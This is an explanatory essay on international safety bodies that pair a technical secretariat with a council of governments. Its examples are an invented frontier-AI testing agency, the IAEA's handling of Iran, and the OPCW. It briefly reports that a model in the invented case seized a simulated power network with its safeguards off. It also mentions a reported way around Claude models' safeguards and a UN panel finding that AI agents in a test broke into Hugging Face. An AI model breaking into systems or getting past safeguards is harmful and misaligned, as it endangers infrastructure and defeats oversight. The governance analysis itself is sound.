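# AI safety bodies that pair a technical secretariat with a council of governments

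## What the two organs do and where their powers meet

An international safety body often has a dual structure, with two organs that each have their own powers. The technical secretariat is a permanent staff of scientists, engineers and analysts who test, inspect or assess things and write reports. The council is a group of ministers or state delegates who read the reports and decide what to do about them. It is called a ministerial council if ministers attend in person.

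Governments set up such bodies because they want facts that all of them can accept, including unwelcome facts about one another, which few would accept from a rival's laboratory. They also want to decide for themselves how to respond, because they could lose money, security or an ally's goodwill. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review that covers 49 proposals for new AI bodies, assigns these two purposes to separate kinds of institution. A body for scientific consensus gives states a shared understanding of a problem but doesn't tell them how to respond. The UN's climate science panel tries to work this way. A body for political consensus is a forum where states look for a common response to a problem, ideally one they already agree they have. A dual structure combines both in one organization, with the scientists working for the politicians.

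In June 2026, foreign governments had no international technical staff to consult when the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The US government was worried by a report of a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. According to *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* in the trade publication Biometric Update, the shutdown raised questions about the evidence behind the order and how anyone could review it.

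No AI body yet has the full form, in which a technical secretariat has the power to inspect and a council acts on its reports. The evidence on how the form works therefore comes from AI bodies that have parts of it and from older agencies that deal with nuclear material and chemical weapons. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), whose founding agreement 29 states signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, has just two organs, a Council and a Secretariat, according to an article-by-article reading by Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law. The functions he lists include matching supply and demand among members, building capacity and aligning technical standards, but not testing or inspection. On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still asking governments to develop a framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres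 calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

### An invented case

Suppose forty states have signed a treaty on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and have set up an agency to carry it out. The agency has a technical secretariat of 120 staff under a director, and a council with fifteen seats, where any decision takes ten votes. A company in one of the richer member states is eight weeks from releasing a new model.

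An employee of the company writes to the secretariat to report that, in internal tests, the model broke into a copy of a power company's control network without human help. The director wants to open a case. Under this treaty he may do so on his own authority, but the council has ten days to halt him. The company's home government dislikes the case but finds only six of the ten votes needed to stop it, so the case goes ahead. If the director had instead needed ten votes to begin, the other nine states would have fallen one short, and he could not have opened the case, even though no government's opinion had changed.

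The secretariat now needs access to the model. The company offers ten days through the online interface its customers will use, with all the safeguards on. The testers ask for four weeks and a version that does not refuse dangerous requests, because they want to know what the model could do for someone who had got past the safeguards. Neither organ can settle this, because the company has the model and only its home government can compel it to hand anything over. The director can ask the company and complain to the council, whose members can press the home government. After some days of this, the company agrees to three weeks, with the unrestricted version for the last five days.

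An AI model evaluation is a set of tasks that testers give a model to learn what it can do and how it behaves. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes safety evaluations as looking for capabilities that carry particular risks (cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, acting autonomously) and checking whether the safeguards work. A tester might place the model in a simulated computer network, give it tools and a goal, run it many times and count the successes. A success shows that the model has the capability, but repeated failures don't prove that the capability is absent, since better tools or a better prompt might have brought it out. Testing before release depends on the developer's cooperation, because the model normally sits on computers that the developer controls. The developer decides which version outsiders see, when and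 for how long, and these terms make up evaluation access. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that a trained model consists of, anyone can test it, but by then nobody can recall it. The first government institutes for this work, in Britain, the United States and Japan, had no regulatory powers and had to negotiate access. Araujo and colleagues think that being part of a government probably helped them, since a company that refused risked stricter enforcement later.

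In the invented case, the testers run the model twenty times against a simulated power company. It refuses every time with its safeguards on, but takes control of the network in six runs with them off. The secretariat works alone at this stage, and its staff make choices that the council will probably never hear about: how well to defend the simulated network, how many runs to pay for, and whether to count a run in which a tester gave a hint. The director then decides how to word the result. He could write that the model "can seize control of a power network", or that it did so in six of twenty simulated runs with its safeguards removed. Both statements rest on the same data, but a minister who reads only the first will be much more frightened.

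The home government has a right to comment on the draft. It takes twelve days to do so and asks the secretariat to add that the simulated network had no human defenders, which is true, and the secretariat adds it. The report then goes to the council in confidence. The director needs the council's consent to publish a summary, so he cannot take the matter to the public himself, although a delegate could leak it.

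When the council meets, the release is nine days away. The delegates can ask the home government to delay it. They can send the report back for more tests, which seems cautious but would use up the nine days. Or they can take note of the report and go on to the next item. Eight states want a delay, four oppose one and three want more tests. No proposal gets the ten votes it needs, so the council does nothing.

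When the council fails to act, a clause called the default rule determines whether a technical decision stands or lapses. If the director's finding triggers a temporary hold that stays in force until the council lifts it, the company has to wait, because the seven states that did not vote for a delay are too few to lift the hold. If the hold lapses unless the council confirms it within a week, the company releases the model on schedule.

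The following spring, the director's term ends and the council takes up the budget, a fifth of which the home government pays. Over lunch, that government's ambassador suggests to the deputy director, without making any threat, that the agency might do well to concentrate on technical standards for a year or two. This is informal governance, influence outside the written procedures, which can run through private consultation, staffing, funding or intelligence sharing. It can also help a secretariat, as when a friendly government with its own testing institute might have told the director, months earlier, which model to look at first.

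### Findings, judgements and the trouble with delegation

The six successful runs are a technical finding, which is the expert organ's to make. The council makes the compliance judgement, deciding whether the company or its home state has broken the treaty and whether the release should wait. How much this separation protects the council depends on how the treaty's drafters wrote the rule. If they forbade the release of any model that takes over a simulated power network in more than one run out of twenty, the finding nearly settles the judgement, and whoever designs the test holds most of the power. If they instead forbade "unacceptable risk", the council still has to decide whether the risk is unacceptable, whatever the testers report.

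In September 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported a finding about an incident in which AI agents, during a test by OpenAI, had broken into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. Researchers had long named three conditions that could lead to loss of control over an AI system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) quotes the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, as saying that all three had now come together in a real system. That describes what happened, but the panel also gave advice when it called for AI safeguards to be adapted. Experts who have just found something alarming seldom leave the advice out. No international council had the power to rule on the separate question of whether OpenAI had failed in some duty.

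Economists and political scientists describe such arrangements in terms of a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who carries it out. Here the governments are the principal and the technical staff are the agent (in a sense unrelated to AI agents). Governments delegate because the staff can find out things that ministers cannot, but this also makes delegation risky. Because the staff know things about a case that the council does not, they can shape a decision that formally belongs to the council, even without being dishonest. The director who chose between two sentences about the power network was using this information advantage whichever sentence he picked. Formal models of delegation start from this trade-off between expertise and control.

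The secretariat knows more about AI than most of the council, but less about a given model than its developer, which trained the model and has had it for months. Some of the council's fifteen member governments are also much better informed than others. Those with a strong testing institute can check or dispute the secretariat's work, while the rest have to trust someone else's assessment. That gap was already wide in October 2024, when Araujo and colleagues compared the first three institutes. Only the British institute had published significant work on concrete evaluations, and the Japanese one planned to draw on research and evaluations by its counterparts abroad. A state that relies on the secretariat for its facts may well defend the secretariat's independence harder than a state that can do without it.

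The staff's formal autonomy is the freedom to act that the founding text gives them. Their actual autonomy is the freedom they have in practice, which may be greater or smaller. For example, a director who may open any case, but has learned that cases against large contributors lead to budget trouble, has less freedom than the treaty grants. Staff at another agency might only have the right to advise, but they have more freedom than their treaty grants if the council has followed their advice for so long that rejecting it would cause a scandal. Comparing only the treaties would wrongly rank the first agency's staff as more autonomous.

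### Six questions for every case

The outcome of the invented case depended on a few rules, each of which can be turned into a question about any body with two organs.

1. Who appoints and removes the technical head? Removal matters at least as much as appointment. A director whom a bare majority can dismiss in the middle of a term has to think about that majority whenever a report is due, and a director who hopes for a second term has to think about whoever will grant it.

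2. Who can start an investigation? The power may lie with the secretariat, with any single member state or with a vote of the council. It also matters what information the staff may act on. The invented case began with a letter from an employee, and a secretariat that could use only what governments officially submitted would have had to put the letter in a drawer.

3. Who controls access to the thing under examination? For AI the answer at present is mostly the developer. On 9 November 2026 nine heads of state or government and nine companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among them, signed a joint text that the Government of the Netherlands published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The developers undertook to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then, a few words later, "as appropriate"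 once more. Oversight stays with national authorities, and the signatories created no inspecting body. Neither the United States nor China signed.

4. Who may publish? A secretariat that can publish has an audience beyond the council and can embarrass a council that sits still. The Paris signatories agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format, so that readers can compare them. They did not settle who decides what is sensitive, and with a dangerous capability that is likely to be the whole dispute, since the details that would convince an outsider may also help an attacker.

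5. What happens if the council does not act? The answer lies partly in the default rule and partly in how hard it is for the council to act at all. WAICO's Council decides by consensus and, when that fails, by two-thirds of the members present and voting, with a quorum of two-thirds of the membership. If all 29 signatories join, a bare quorum is 20 states and 14 votes carry a decision, which is less than half the membership (Magliveras puts the number at 13). Since the agreement enters into force after only three ratifications, a very small group could be taking the decisions at first. A council that needed all 29 votes would often be stuck, and the default rule would then do much of its work for it.

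6. Who pays? Compulsory contributions on a fixed scale give a secretariat some safety from any one government's displeasure. Voluntary gifts give it less, and the giver can often say what the money is for. WAICO may take both, and from a wide circle: besides its members' annual dues, Magliveras lists contributions from governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, as well as income from cooperative projects. The Council has to approve outside contributions, and they must not distort the organisation's purposes. For an organisation that matches supply with demand this may do no harm. A secretariat that tested AI models and drew part of its budget from the companies that make them would have a harder time persuading anyone of its findings.

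## The International Atomic Energy Agency: inspectors report, governors judge

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna has the full dual structure that AI bodies still lack, so people who propose an AI agency often use it as a model. Its inspectors apply safeguards, which are checks that a state is using its nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. A state without nuclear weapons that joins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) signs a safeguards agreement with the Agency, declares its nuclear material and lets inspectors verify the declaration. A Director General, currently the Argentine diplomat Rafael Grossi, leads the staff. The council is the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. All IAEA member states meet once a year in a General Conference, which elects most of the Board and approves the budget.

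### From the inspector to the Security Council

Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, sets out how the agency handles breaches. Inspectors report any breach to the Director General, who is formally required to pass their report to the Board. If the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to correct it and must report it to all IAEA members and to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. If the state does not correct the non-compliance within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off nuclear assistance and ask for the return of material and equipment. On the Board's recommendation, the General Conference can suspend a persistent offender's membership rights by a two-thirds vote.

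These penalties do little to a state that no longer wants the Agency's help. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind all UN members, and the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain can each veto them. Article III.B.4 provides a second route to the Security Council by requiring the Agency to notify it of any question within the Council's competence, even if nobody has found non-compliance.

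The drafters left two gaps in this procedure. They gave the inspectors the duty of "determining whether there is compliance", but tied the consequences to a finding of non-compliance by the Board, so both the inspectors and the Board have some claim to make the judgement. They also required the Board to report non-compliance but set no deadline. Both gaps later mattered in the case of Iran.

Under Article XII, inspectors have access at any time to all the places, data and people they need to account for safeguarded material. The Agency consults the state about which inspectors to send, and the state may have its own officials accompany them as long as this causes no delay. But if a government refuses them entry, the inspectors can only report the refusal to headquarters in Vienna.

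### Seats, staff and money

The General Conference elects 22 of the 35 governors for two-year terms, and most of those states cannot stand again immediately for the same kind of seat. The outgoing Board fills the other 13 seats by designating the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, and then the most advanced member in any of eight world regions not represented among the ten. A designated state serves for one year, but the Board can designate it again every year. The leading nuclear powers can therefore stay on the Board indefinitely while smaller states rotate on and off.

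Each governor has one vote, and none has a veto. Most decisions take a simple majority of those present and voting, with a quorum of two-thirds of the Board. Abstentions don't count as votes, so an abstention lowers the number of votes needed to pass a resolution. A member that owes two years' contributions loses its vote, unless the General Conference accepts that the failure to pay was beyond the member's control.

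The Board appoints the Director General for four years, with the General Conference's approval, and the Statute does not limit the number of terms. The Director General is under the Board's authority and control, so the Board as a body can give him orders, but the Statute has no procedure for dismissing him before his term ends. He appoints the staff. Neither he nor they may take instructions from anyone outside the Agency, including any single government, however large, and the members promise not to try to influence them.

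A government may still have something that the Director General wants. In November 2026 Grossi was a candidate to succeed António Guterres as UN Secretary-General, and any permanent member of the Security Council can veto a candidate for that post. That month he proposed a Russian official, Alexei Ferapontov, as one of his deputies. Ukraine had put Ferapontov under sanctions for his part in Russian efforts to legitimise the occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. La Nación's *Polémica en plena carrera por la ONU* (2026) reported that Ukraine's foreign minister called the choice unacceptable and linked it to the UN race. Grossi answered that staffing was his business and that he was appointing a professional, not a country. On 4 December the Security Council had still not chosen anyone, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). There is no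 sign that Grossi's candidacy influenced the appointment or any inspection report, but the rule against taking instructions cannot stop a Director General from thinking about which governments he will need next.

The inspectors' funding is better protected. The Director General drafts the budget, the Board submits it and the General Conference approves it, and both bodies need a two-thirds majority. Inspection counts as an administrative expense, which all members have to share on a scale modelled on the UN's. Voluntary gifts go into a general fund that the Board spends with the General Conference's approval. A rich state therefore can't easily pay for inspections of its enemies and refuse to pay for the rest. But members with slightly more than a third of the votes can block a budget increase.

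### Iran: what the staff found

The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006 for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared nuclear activities. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Security Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear work and, when Iran did not, imposed several rounds of sanctions. The Statute's referral procedure led to Security Council action in this case because none of the five permanent members used its veto. A 2015 nuclear deal suspended the sanctions, but they resumed in 2025 after the United States and Iran failed to agree on how to restore the deal.

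By then the inspectors had spent years on a second investigation, which began in 2018 and concerned traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared, according to USIP's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* (2024). Access was also getting harder. The Jerusalem Post dates the first serious restrictions to 2021, when Iran kept inspectors out of a workshop at Karaj and the Agency could not fully restore its monitoring of the nuclear programme.

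*NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the resolution the IAEA's Board adopted on 12 June, repeats the main conclusions of a long report Grossi had sent the governors that spring. The staff had concluded that Iran failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three sites, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, and that these had belonged to an organised, undeclared programme that ran until the early 2000s. Iran had kept nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment at Turquzabad from 2009 until 2018 and then moved it, and the Agency did not know where. Some material from experiments with uranium metal between 1995 and 2000 was also unaccounted for. The staff could not tell whether it had been used up, had been mixed with declared stocks or was still outside their control.

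Most of this is technical finding as defined earlier, a statement about particles, places and quantities. But the conclusion that Iran "did not declare" material goes further. The safeguards agreement obliges Iran to declare it, so accepting the conclusion means accepting most of the case for a breach. The staff did not use the word "non-compliance" or claim that Iran was building a bomb. Grossi said he could not give an assurance that the programme was exclusively peaceful.

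### What the Board concluded, and when

The Board used different verbs in its resolution for the Director General's conclusions and its own judgments. In the preamble, it is "noting" his conclusions. In the operative part, it "finds" that Iran's many failures to cooperate since 2019 constitute non-compliance in the sense of Article XII.C, and that Grossi's inability to give an assurance raises questions for the Security Council.

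The vote was 19 to 3 with 11 abstentions (UN Geneva, 2025). Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, and Paraguay and Venezuela were unable to vote, according to SpaceWar's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). Iran replied the same day that it would open a new enrichment site, and DW quoted its officials as saying they had no choice but to respond to a "political resolution".

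The staff's report left the governors little room to decide whether Iran was in breach, but they still had a great deal of discretion over timing. Between June 2020 and November 2024, the Board had passed five resolutions that called on Iran to cooperate without finding it in non-compliance under Article XII.C. When the Board did make that finding, it put off the report to the Security Council that the Statute requires, saying only that it would address the "timing and content" later.

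The United States, Britain, France and Germany moved to send the report after a delay of almost fifteen months. According to their joint statement, the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the Board had held the report back in June, September and November 2025 and again in March and June 2026, each time to give Iran a chance to change course. The four governments described reporting as a "mandatory obligation" of the Board, but they had accepted the delay and had sponsored the resolution that began it.

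In the invented case in the previous section, a default rule settled what happened when the council could not agree. The IAEA's drafters wrote a duty to report non-compliance but no such rule. If they had provided that a finding of non-compliance goes to the Security Council after ninety days unless the Board votes to hold it, a majority would have had to defend each delay in public. Instead, the finding on Iran stayed with the Board until a majority wanted to move it. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* explains that this took a further resolution.

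The Board had political reasons for the delay. Referral to the Security Council is its strongest step, and the Board can no longer threaten referral once it has made one. In June 2025 American and Iranian negotiators were also about to meet, and the governors stated their support for the talks in the resolution. It is the Board's job to weigh such reasons. No technical fact about uranium held up the referral, so the Board, not the inspectors, was responsible for how long it took.

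The governors passed two more resolutions between the finding and the referral. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* describes the first, from November 2025. In the second, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), passed that June, the governors recalled their finding of a year earlier and again postponed the report to the Security Council.

| Date of vote | What the Board did | For | Against | Abstained | Source |
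|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June 2024 | Censured Iran over undeclared sites | 20 | 2 | 12 | USIP |
| 12 June 2025 | Found non-compliance, postponed the report | 19 | 3 | 11 | UN Geneva |
| 20 November 2025 | Demanded full compliance and information on uranium stocks | 19 | 3 | 12 | Arms Control Association |
| 10 June 2026 | Recalled the finding, postponed the report again | 21 | 3 | 10 | IAEA |
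| 9 September 2026 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 | Arms Control Association |

The simple majority rule decided all five votes. If the Board had needed two-thirds of all its seats, like the council in the invented case, a resolution would have required 24 votes, and none of the five would have passed, even with the same inspectors and evidence.

The rule also postponed the problem of great-power vetoes. Russia and China voted against the referral but couldn't veto it on the IAEA board, as they can at the UN Security Council, where the case went next. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral an "exercise in futility" for this reason in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). He may be right about sanctions. But the referral put a majority judgement on record that governments can cite if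 they want to act on their own outside the UN, and its sponsors may have wanted no more than that.

### The inspectors lose their access

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day after the Board's finding, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. According to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), Iran had just declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due to visit it on 13 June. They have still not seen it, and the Agency does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material.

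The Agency's report of 13 November 2026, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), includes a chronology of what followed. The Agency stopped its work when the attacks began, and at the end of June it withdrew all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Grossi replied that a state cannot suspend a safeguards agreement under any circumstances. He then negotiated with Iran, which the Board could not do for him. On 9 September 2025, in Cairo, he and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement on procedures for inspecting all of Iran's declared facilities, including the bombed ones.

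In November 2025 Grossi told the Board that inspectors had gone back and inspected many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025). They did not get into the bombed ones. Inspectors had once had the right to go anywhere at any time, but now they had to request each visit. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman said in ABNA's *Grossi* that under the new law the government had to clear every request with the Supreme National Security Council, the country's top security body.

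On 20 November 2025 the Board adopted its next resolution, and on the same day Iran informed Grossi that the Cairo agreement was over. This is the clearest case in the episode of one organ upsetting the other's work. The Director General had negotiated for access with a state that wanted less pressure, and the governors then increased the pressure. The effect of the vote is hard to judge, because inspectors had not gained access to a single bombed site in the ten weeks the agreement was in force, and Iran might have dropped it anyway. Still, Grossi had to get the inspectors in without controlling the Board, whose votes Iran was reacting to, and Iran had no reason to treat him and the Board as separate.

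A second war began on 28 February 2026. From June to August the inspectors had no access to any nuclear facility in Iran, according to the four Western governments. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reported that they visited the Bushehr power plant from 12 to 15 September. Bushehr runs on low-enriched Russian uranium, and few people worry about it. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that on 19 November the same four governments again pressed Iran at the Board to let inspectors return to the bombed sites, and accused it of "stonewalling".

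### Each organ accused of doing the other's work

Russia, China and Iran condemned the referral of September 2026 in a joint statement. They wrote that it had no legal basis and "risks politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter". The resolution's four sponsors also wanted to be seen as leaving the matter to the experts, and had called their text "technical and balanced".

The Russian and Chinese complaint is legally weak, because Article XII.C requires the Board to report the non-compliance it finds, and the Board had made that finding more than a year earlier. It is stronger as an objection to the timing. The Board treated a legal duty as optional for fifteen months, then performed it during a war between one of the sponsors and the accused state. The staff's reports had become more worrying in the meantime, but so had the military situation, and outsiders can't tell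 which of the two influenced the votes.

Iran also accused the staff, and its mission in Vienna demanded an end to "unprofessional, unobjective, semi-technical, and politically influenced reporting". The charge has some support in the texts. In the summer of 2026 Grossi wrote that the lack of access was a matter of "proliferation concern and compliance" that needed attention "with the utmost urgency". Concern and urgency are assessments, and judging compliance is the Board's role.

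According to The Straits Times, the Agency estimates that before the attacks Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade and enough for ten bombs if enriched further. The Agency believes that more than 200 kg of it is still at one site, but nobody has been able to check. A report that listed this only as an unverified item would have been neutral in tone but would have misled any minister who did not know what 60 per cent means. Iran did not dispute that the inspectors had been unable to visit the bombed sites. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the Board that safe access to them was "materially impossible".

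The main disagreement is over who is to blame. Iran's foreign ministry attributes the alleged non-compliance to the American and Israeli attacks, as Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reported. The attacks cannot explain the June 2025 finding, which concerned Iran's conduct since 2019 and came a day before the first bomb. Iran's argument is stronger when applied to the access it has refused since then. The Agency acknowledged in its November report that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. But Iran has also failed to send updated accounts of its nuclear material, which it could do without admitting inspectors to damaged sites.

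Iran also complained that the Agency had not condemned the attacks, and gave this as a reason for suspending cooperation. Grossi did tell the Board that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate the UN Charter, international law and the Agency's own Statute. Condemning two member states by name would have meant making a judgment that belongs to the Board, and one of those states is a leading sponsor of the Board's resolutions on Iran. A technical head in his position will look partial to someone whatever he says.

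The Board decides when a case becomes a breach, but it has let the inspectors largely decide when the case is closed. In the resolution of June 2025, the governors wrote that the Board would have no more need to act if Iran provided the information and access and the secretariat could then report the issues as no longer outstanding.

### Where the leads come from

Inspectors who visit only declared sites can confirm only what a state has chosen to show them. To find undeclared sites they need leads, and some of the best come from member states' satellites and spies. Under Article VIII of the Statute, each member should give the Agency whatever information would be helpful "in the judgement of the member", so governments can choose which intelligence to share.

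Suppose a government's satellite takes a picture of lorries leaving a warehouse that another state has never declared. The government gives the picture and the coordinates to the Director General. His staff compare them with the other state's declaration, ask that state for an explanation and request a visit. If they get in, they wipe dust from the walls and send it to a laboratory. If the laboratory finds particles of processed uranium, the Agency has its own evidence and can put the result to the state without mentioning the photograph.

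The objection to using intelligence from governments is that it corrupts the staff's neutrality even when every photograph is genuine. The supplying government chooses which country's warehouses to photograph and when to hand over the pictures, perhaps a month before a Board meeting. It can hold back pictures of an ally. It may also insist on secrecy to protect its sources, which leaves the accused state to answer a charge without seeing the evidence and most governors unable to check it. The governments with the best intelligence on Iran probably include those that bombed it, so Iranian officials have reason to distrust their leads and to worry that what inspectors learn on a visit will reach those governments.

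Defenders of using intelligence reply that the Agency has no other way to catch a state that hides its activities well. Refusing all intelligence would treat honest and dishonest states alike, which would benefit the dishonest ones. The staff can also protect themselves by using intelligence only to decide where to look and basing their findings on what they measure. The Board's case against Iran drew on uranium particles at undeclared locations and on Iran's failure to explain them, and the quality of that evidence doesn't depend on who first pointed to the sites.

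This reply addresses the worry about false accusations better than the worry about selective ones. Laboratory tests can find traces of undeclared nuclear material at a particular site, but they can't show that the Agency would have looked as hard at a similar site in a country with more powerful allies. A secretariat could reduce that bias by taking leads from many governments, buying commercial satellite images and recording which leads it followed and which it dropped. It could not remove the bias, because most leads would still come from a few well-equipped states. For AI, the nearest equivalent is a tip from a national testing institute or a company's employee about which model to examine. The same problem would arise if nearly all the tips came from one country and concerned another country's companies.

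### Reporting without the power to enter

Iran has kept inspectors out of its most sensitive sites for well over a year, and the Agency could not stop it. The staff can still report a problem, because a safeguards agreement puts the burden of proof on the state. Inspectors need to be able to conclude that Iran did not divert uranium to a weapon, and they don't have to prove that it did. In November 2026 Grossi reported that they could not reach that conclusion. Under the agreement, inspectors can also report the denial of access itself, and the Board can treat it as a breach. If an AI treaty required testers to prove that a model was dangerous before any action could follow, developers would have a strong reason to keep them out.

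A statement that the Agency cannot verify Iran's stock is weaker than a finding, however often the Agency repeats it. The figure of 440.9 kg describes the stock on 13 June 2025. Each month without a visit makes that figure less reliable as a guide to what exists now, and makes it harder for inspectors to reconstruct the record if they do return. The absence of verification also doesn't show that anyone has diverted anything, and a government that wants to attack Iran and one that wants to leave it alone can both quote the same report accurately.

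The state also decides which sites inspectors can visit. In September 2026 Iran let them into Bushehr, the site that mattered least, much as the company in the invented case first offered its testers the ordinary customer version of the model. Such a visit helps the Agency a little and lets the host answer the charge that it has shut inspectors out completely.

Verification can resolve concerns when a government cooperates. *IAEA chief underscores commitment to nuclear safety and verification* (Global Issues, 2026) reported that at the General Conference in September 2026, Grossi cited the verification of Syria's compliance as an example of a problem becoming a normal case. With Iran, he can only try to persuade. His November report proposed "technical and gradual measures" that might bring inspectors back and help towards a wider agreement. Iran's president had already told an American television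 channel that his country would submit to verification only as part of a diplomatic deal, and Iran has since told the Agency that inspections cannot resume while the United States threatens it militarily. Tehran now bargains over access with Washington, in talks that neither the Director General nor the Board controls.

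## The chemical weapons agency: a secretariat that gained the power to name culprits

At the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, the secretariat's inspectors report their findings to member governments, which judge them, much as at the nuclear agency. The member states have twice voted to change the balance between the secretariat and themselves. In 2002 they dismissed the Director-General in the middle of his term, and in 2018 they gave the secretariat the task of identifying who had used chemical weapons in Syria.

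The Chemical Weapons Convention, which 193 states have joined, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of these weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII* creates three organs:

- The Conference of the States Parties includes every member and normally meets once a year. It is the principal organ, and it adopts the budget, elects the Council, appoints the Director-General and can issue guidelines to both.
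- The Executive Council has 41 members with two-year terms. Each region has a fixed number of seats and reserves some of them for the states with the largest chemical industries. No state has a permanent seat or a veto.
- The Technical Secretariat carries out the inspections. Its Director-General serves for four years and can have one more term. If his staff have doubts about a state's compliance and cannot clear them up with that state, they have to inform the Council.

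The Council can ask a state to correct a breach, recommend measures to the Conference or, in grave and urgent cases, take the matter directly to the UN General Assembly and Security Council.

The two political organs count votes on matters of substance differently. The Council needs two-thirds of all its members, which is 28 of 41, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The Conference needs two-thirds of those present and voting, so abstentions are not counted. The Conference is also supposed to decide by consensus where it can, and its chairman must delay any vote for 24 hours to seek consensus.

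### The challenge inspection

Most OPCW inspectors visit sites that a state has declared. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX* also lets any member demand a challenge inspection, meant for sites a state may have hidden, at any place in another member's territory or under its control.

If a government suspects that a neighbour is making nerve agent in a pesticide factory, it can send a request to the Council and the Director-General at the same time, with the information behind its suspicion. The Director-General checks that the request is in order and starts preparing the inspection at once. He must notify the neighbour at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach its border.

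The Council also has 12 hours after receiving the request to stop the inspection. It can do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention, and only if three-quarters of all its members, or 31, vote to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. If the Council can't agree, or can't meet in time, the inspection goes ahead. If the drafters had required an ordinary Council decision to begin an inspection, 14 reluctant members could have blocked it.

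At the factory, the host must give the inspectors enough access to establish the relevant facts. It may protect equipment and secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, and suggest other ways to show that it has kept the rules. The accuser can ask to send an observer. The host may refuse, but the inspectors must record the refusal in their report, along with their findings and their opinion of how well the host cooperated. The Director-General sends the report to every member state.

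The Council judges only after this whether the host has broken the Convention and whether the accuser abused the right to request an inspection. If it finds abuse, it can consider making the accuser pay part of the cost.

This default rule is about as favourable to inspectors as governments are likely to accept. Yet no state is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Convention came into force in 1997.

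Part of the explanation is that the Secretariat can't start such an inspection, however strong the Director-General's suspicions. The rule protects an inspection from the Council only once a government has requested it. That government must make a formal accusation in its own name and reveal some of what it knows, which may expose a spy or show how good its satellites are. The accused can respond by requesting an inspection of one of the accuser's military sites. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the host has moved the evidence, the accuser may have helped a guilty state clear its name.

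The default rule may add to this reluctance, because under Article IX the accuser acts alone, whereas if the Council had to approve each inspection, it could share the blame with 27 other governments. A government with doubts can instead ask the other state for a clarification, which that state must provide within ten days. If the answer is poor, the government can ask the Council to have experts examine the matter. These steps are slower but do less diplomatic damage.

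The rule lets an inspection go ahead when the Council is undecided, but it can't force a host to admit the inspectors. If the host turned them away at the border, the OPCW could do little more than report the refusal, much like the nuclear inspectors in Iran. The unused right to request an inspection might still deter some states from cheating, since they can't be sure that nobody will use it. This effect is hard to measure, and it probably weakens as years pass without a request.

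### The dismissal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian, became the OPCW's first Director-General in May 1997. Three years later the Conference renewed his appointment by acclamation for a second term running until May 2005. He lost the post in April 2002 and challenged his dismissal before the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. Its *Judgment No. 2232* of 2003 gives both sides' versions.

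The United States, a major contributor to the budget, asked Bustani to resign in February 2002. It accused him of poor financial management, a lack of transparency, negligence, destroying staff morale and betraying the trust of the member states. On 21 March it asked the Council to call for his resignation by the end of the month. Seventeen members voted for the motion, five against, and 18 abstained. It needed 28 votes, so it failed.

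The United States then asked for a special session of the Conference, which any member can obtain with the support of a third of the membership. On 22 April, 48 states voted to dismiss Bustani immediately, 7 voted against and 43 abstained. Abstentions had saved him in the Council a month earlier, but they don't count in the Conference. The motion therefore passed with 48 of 55 votes, far more than the required two-thirds, although fewer than half of the states that took part had voted for it.

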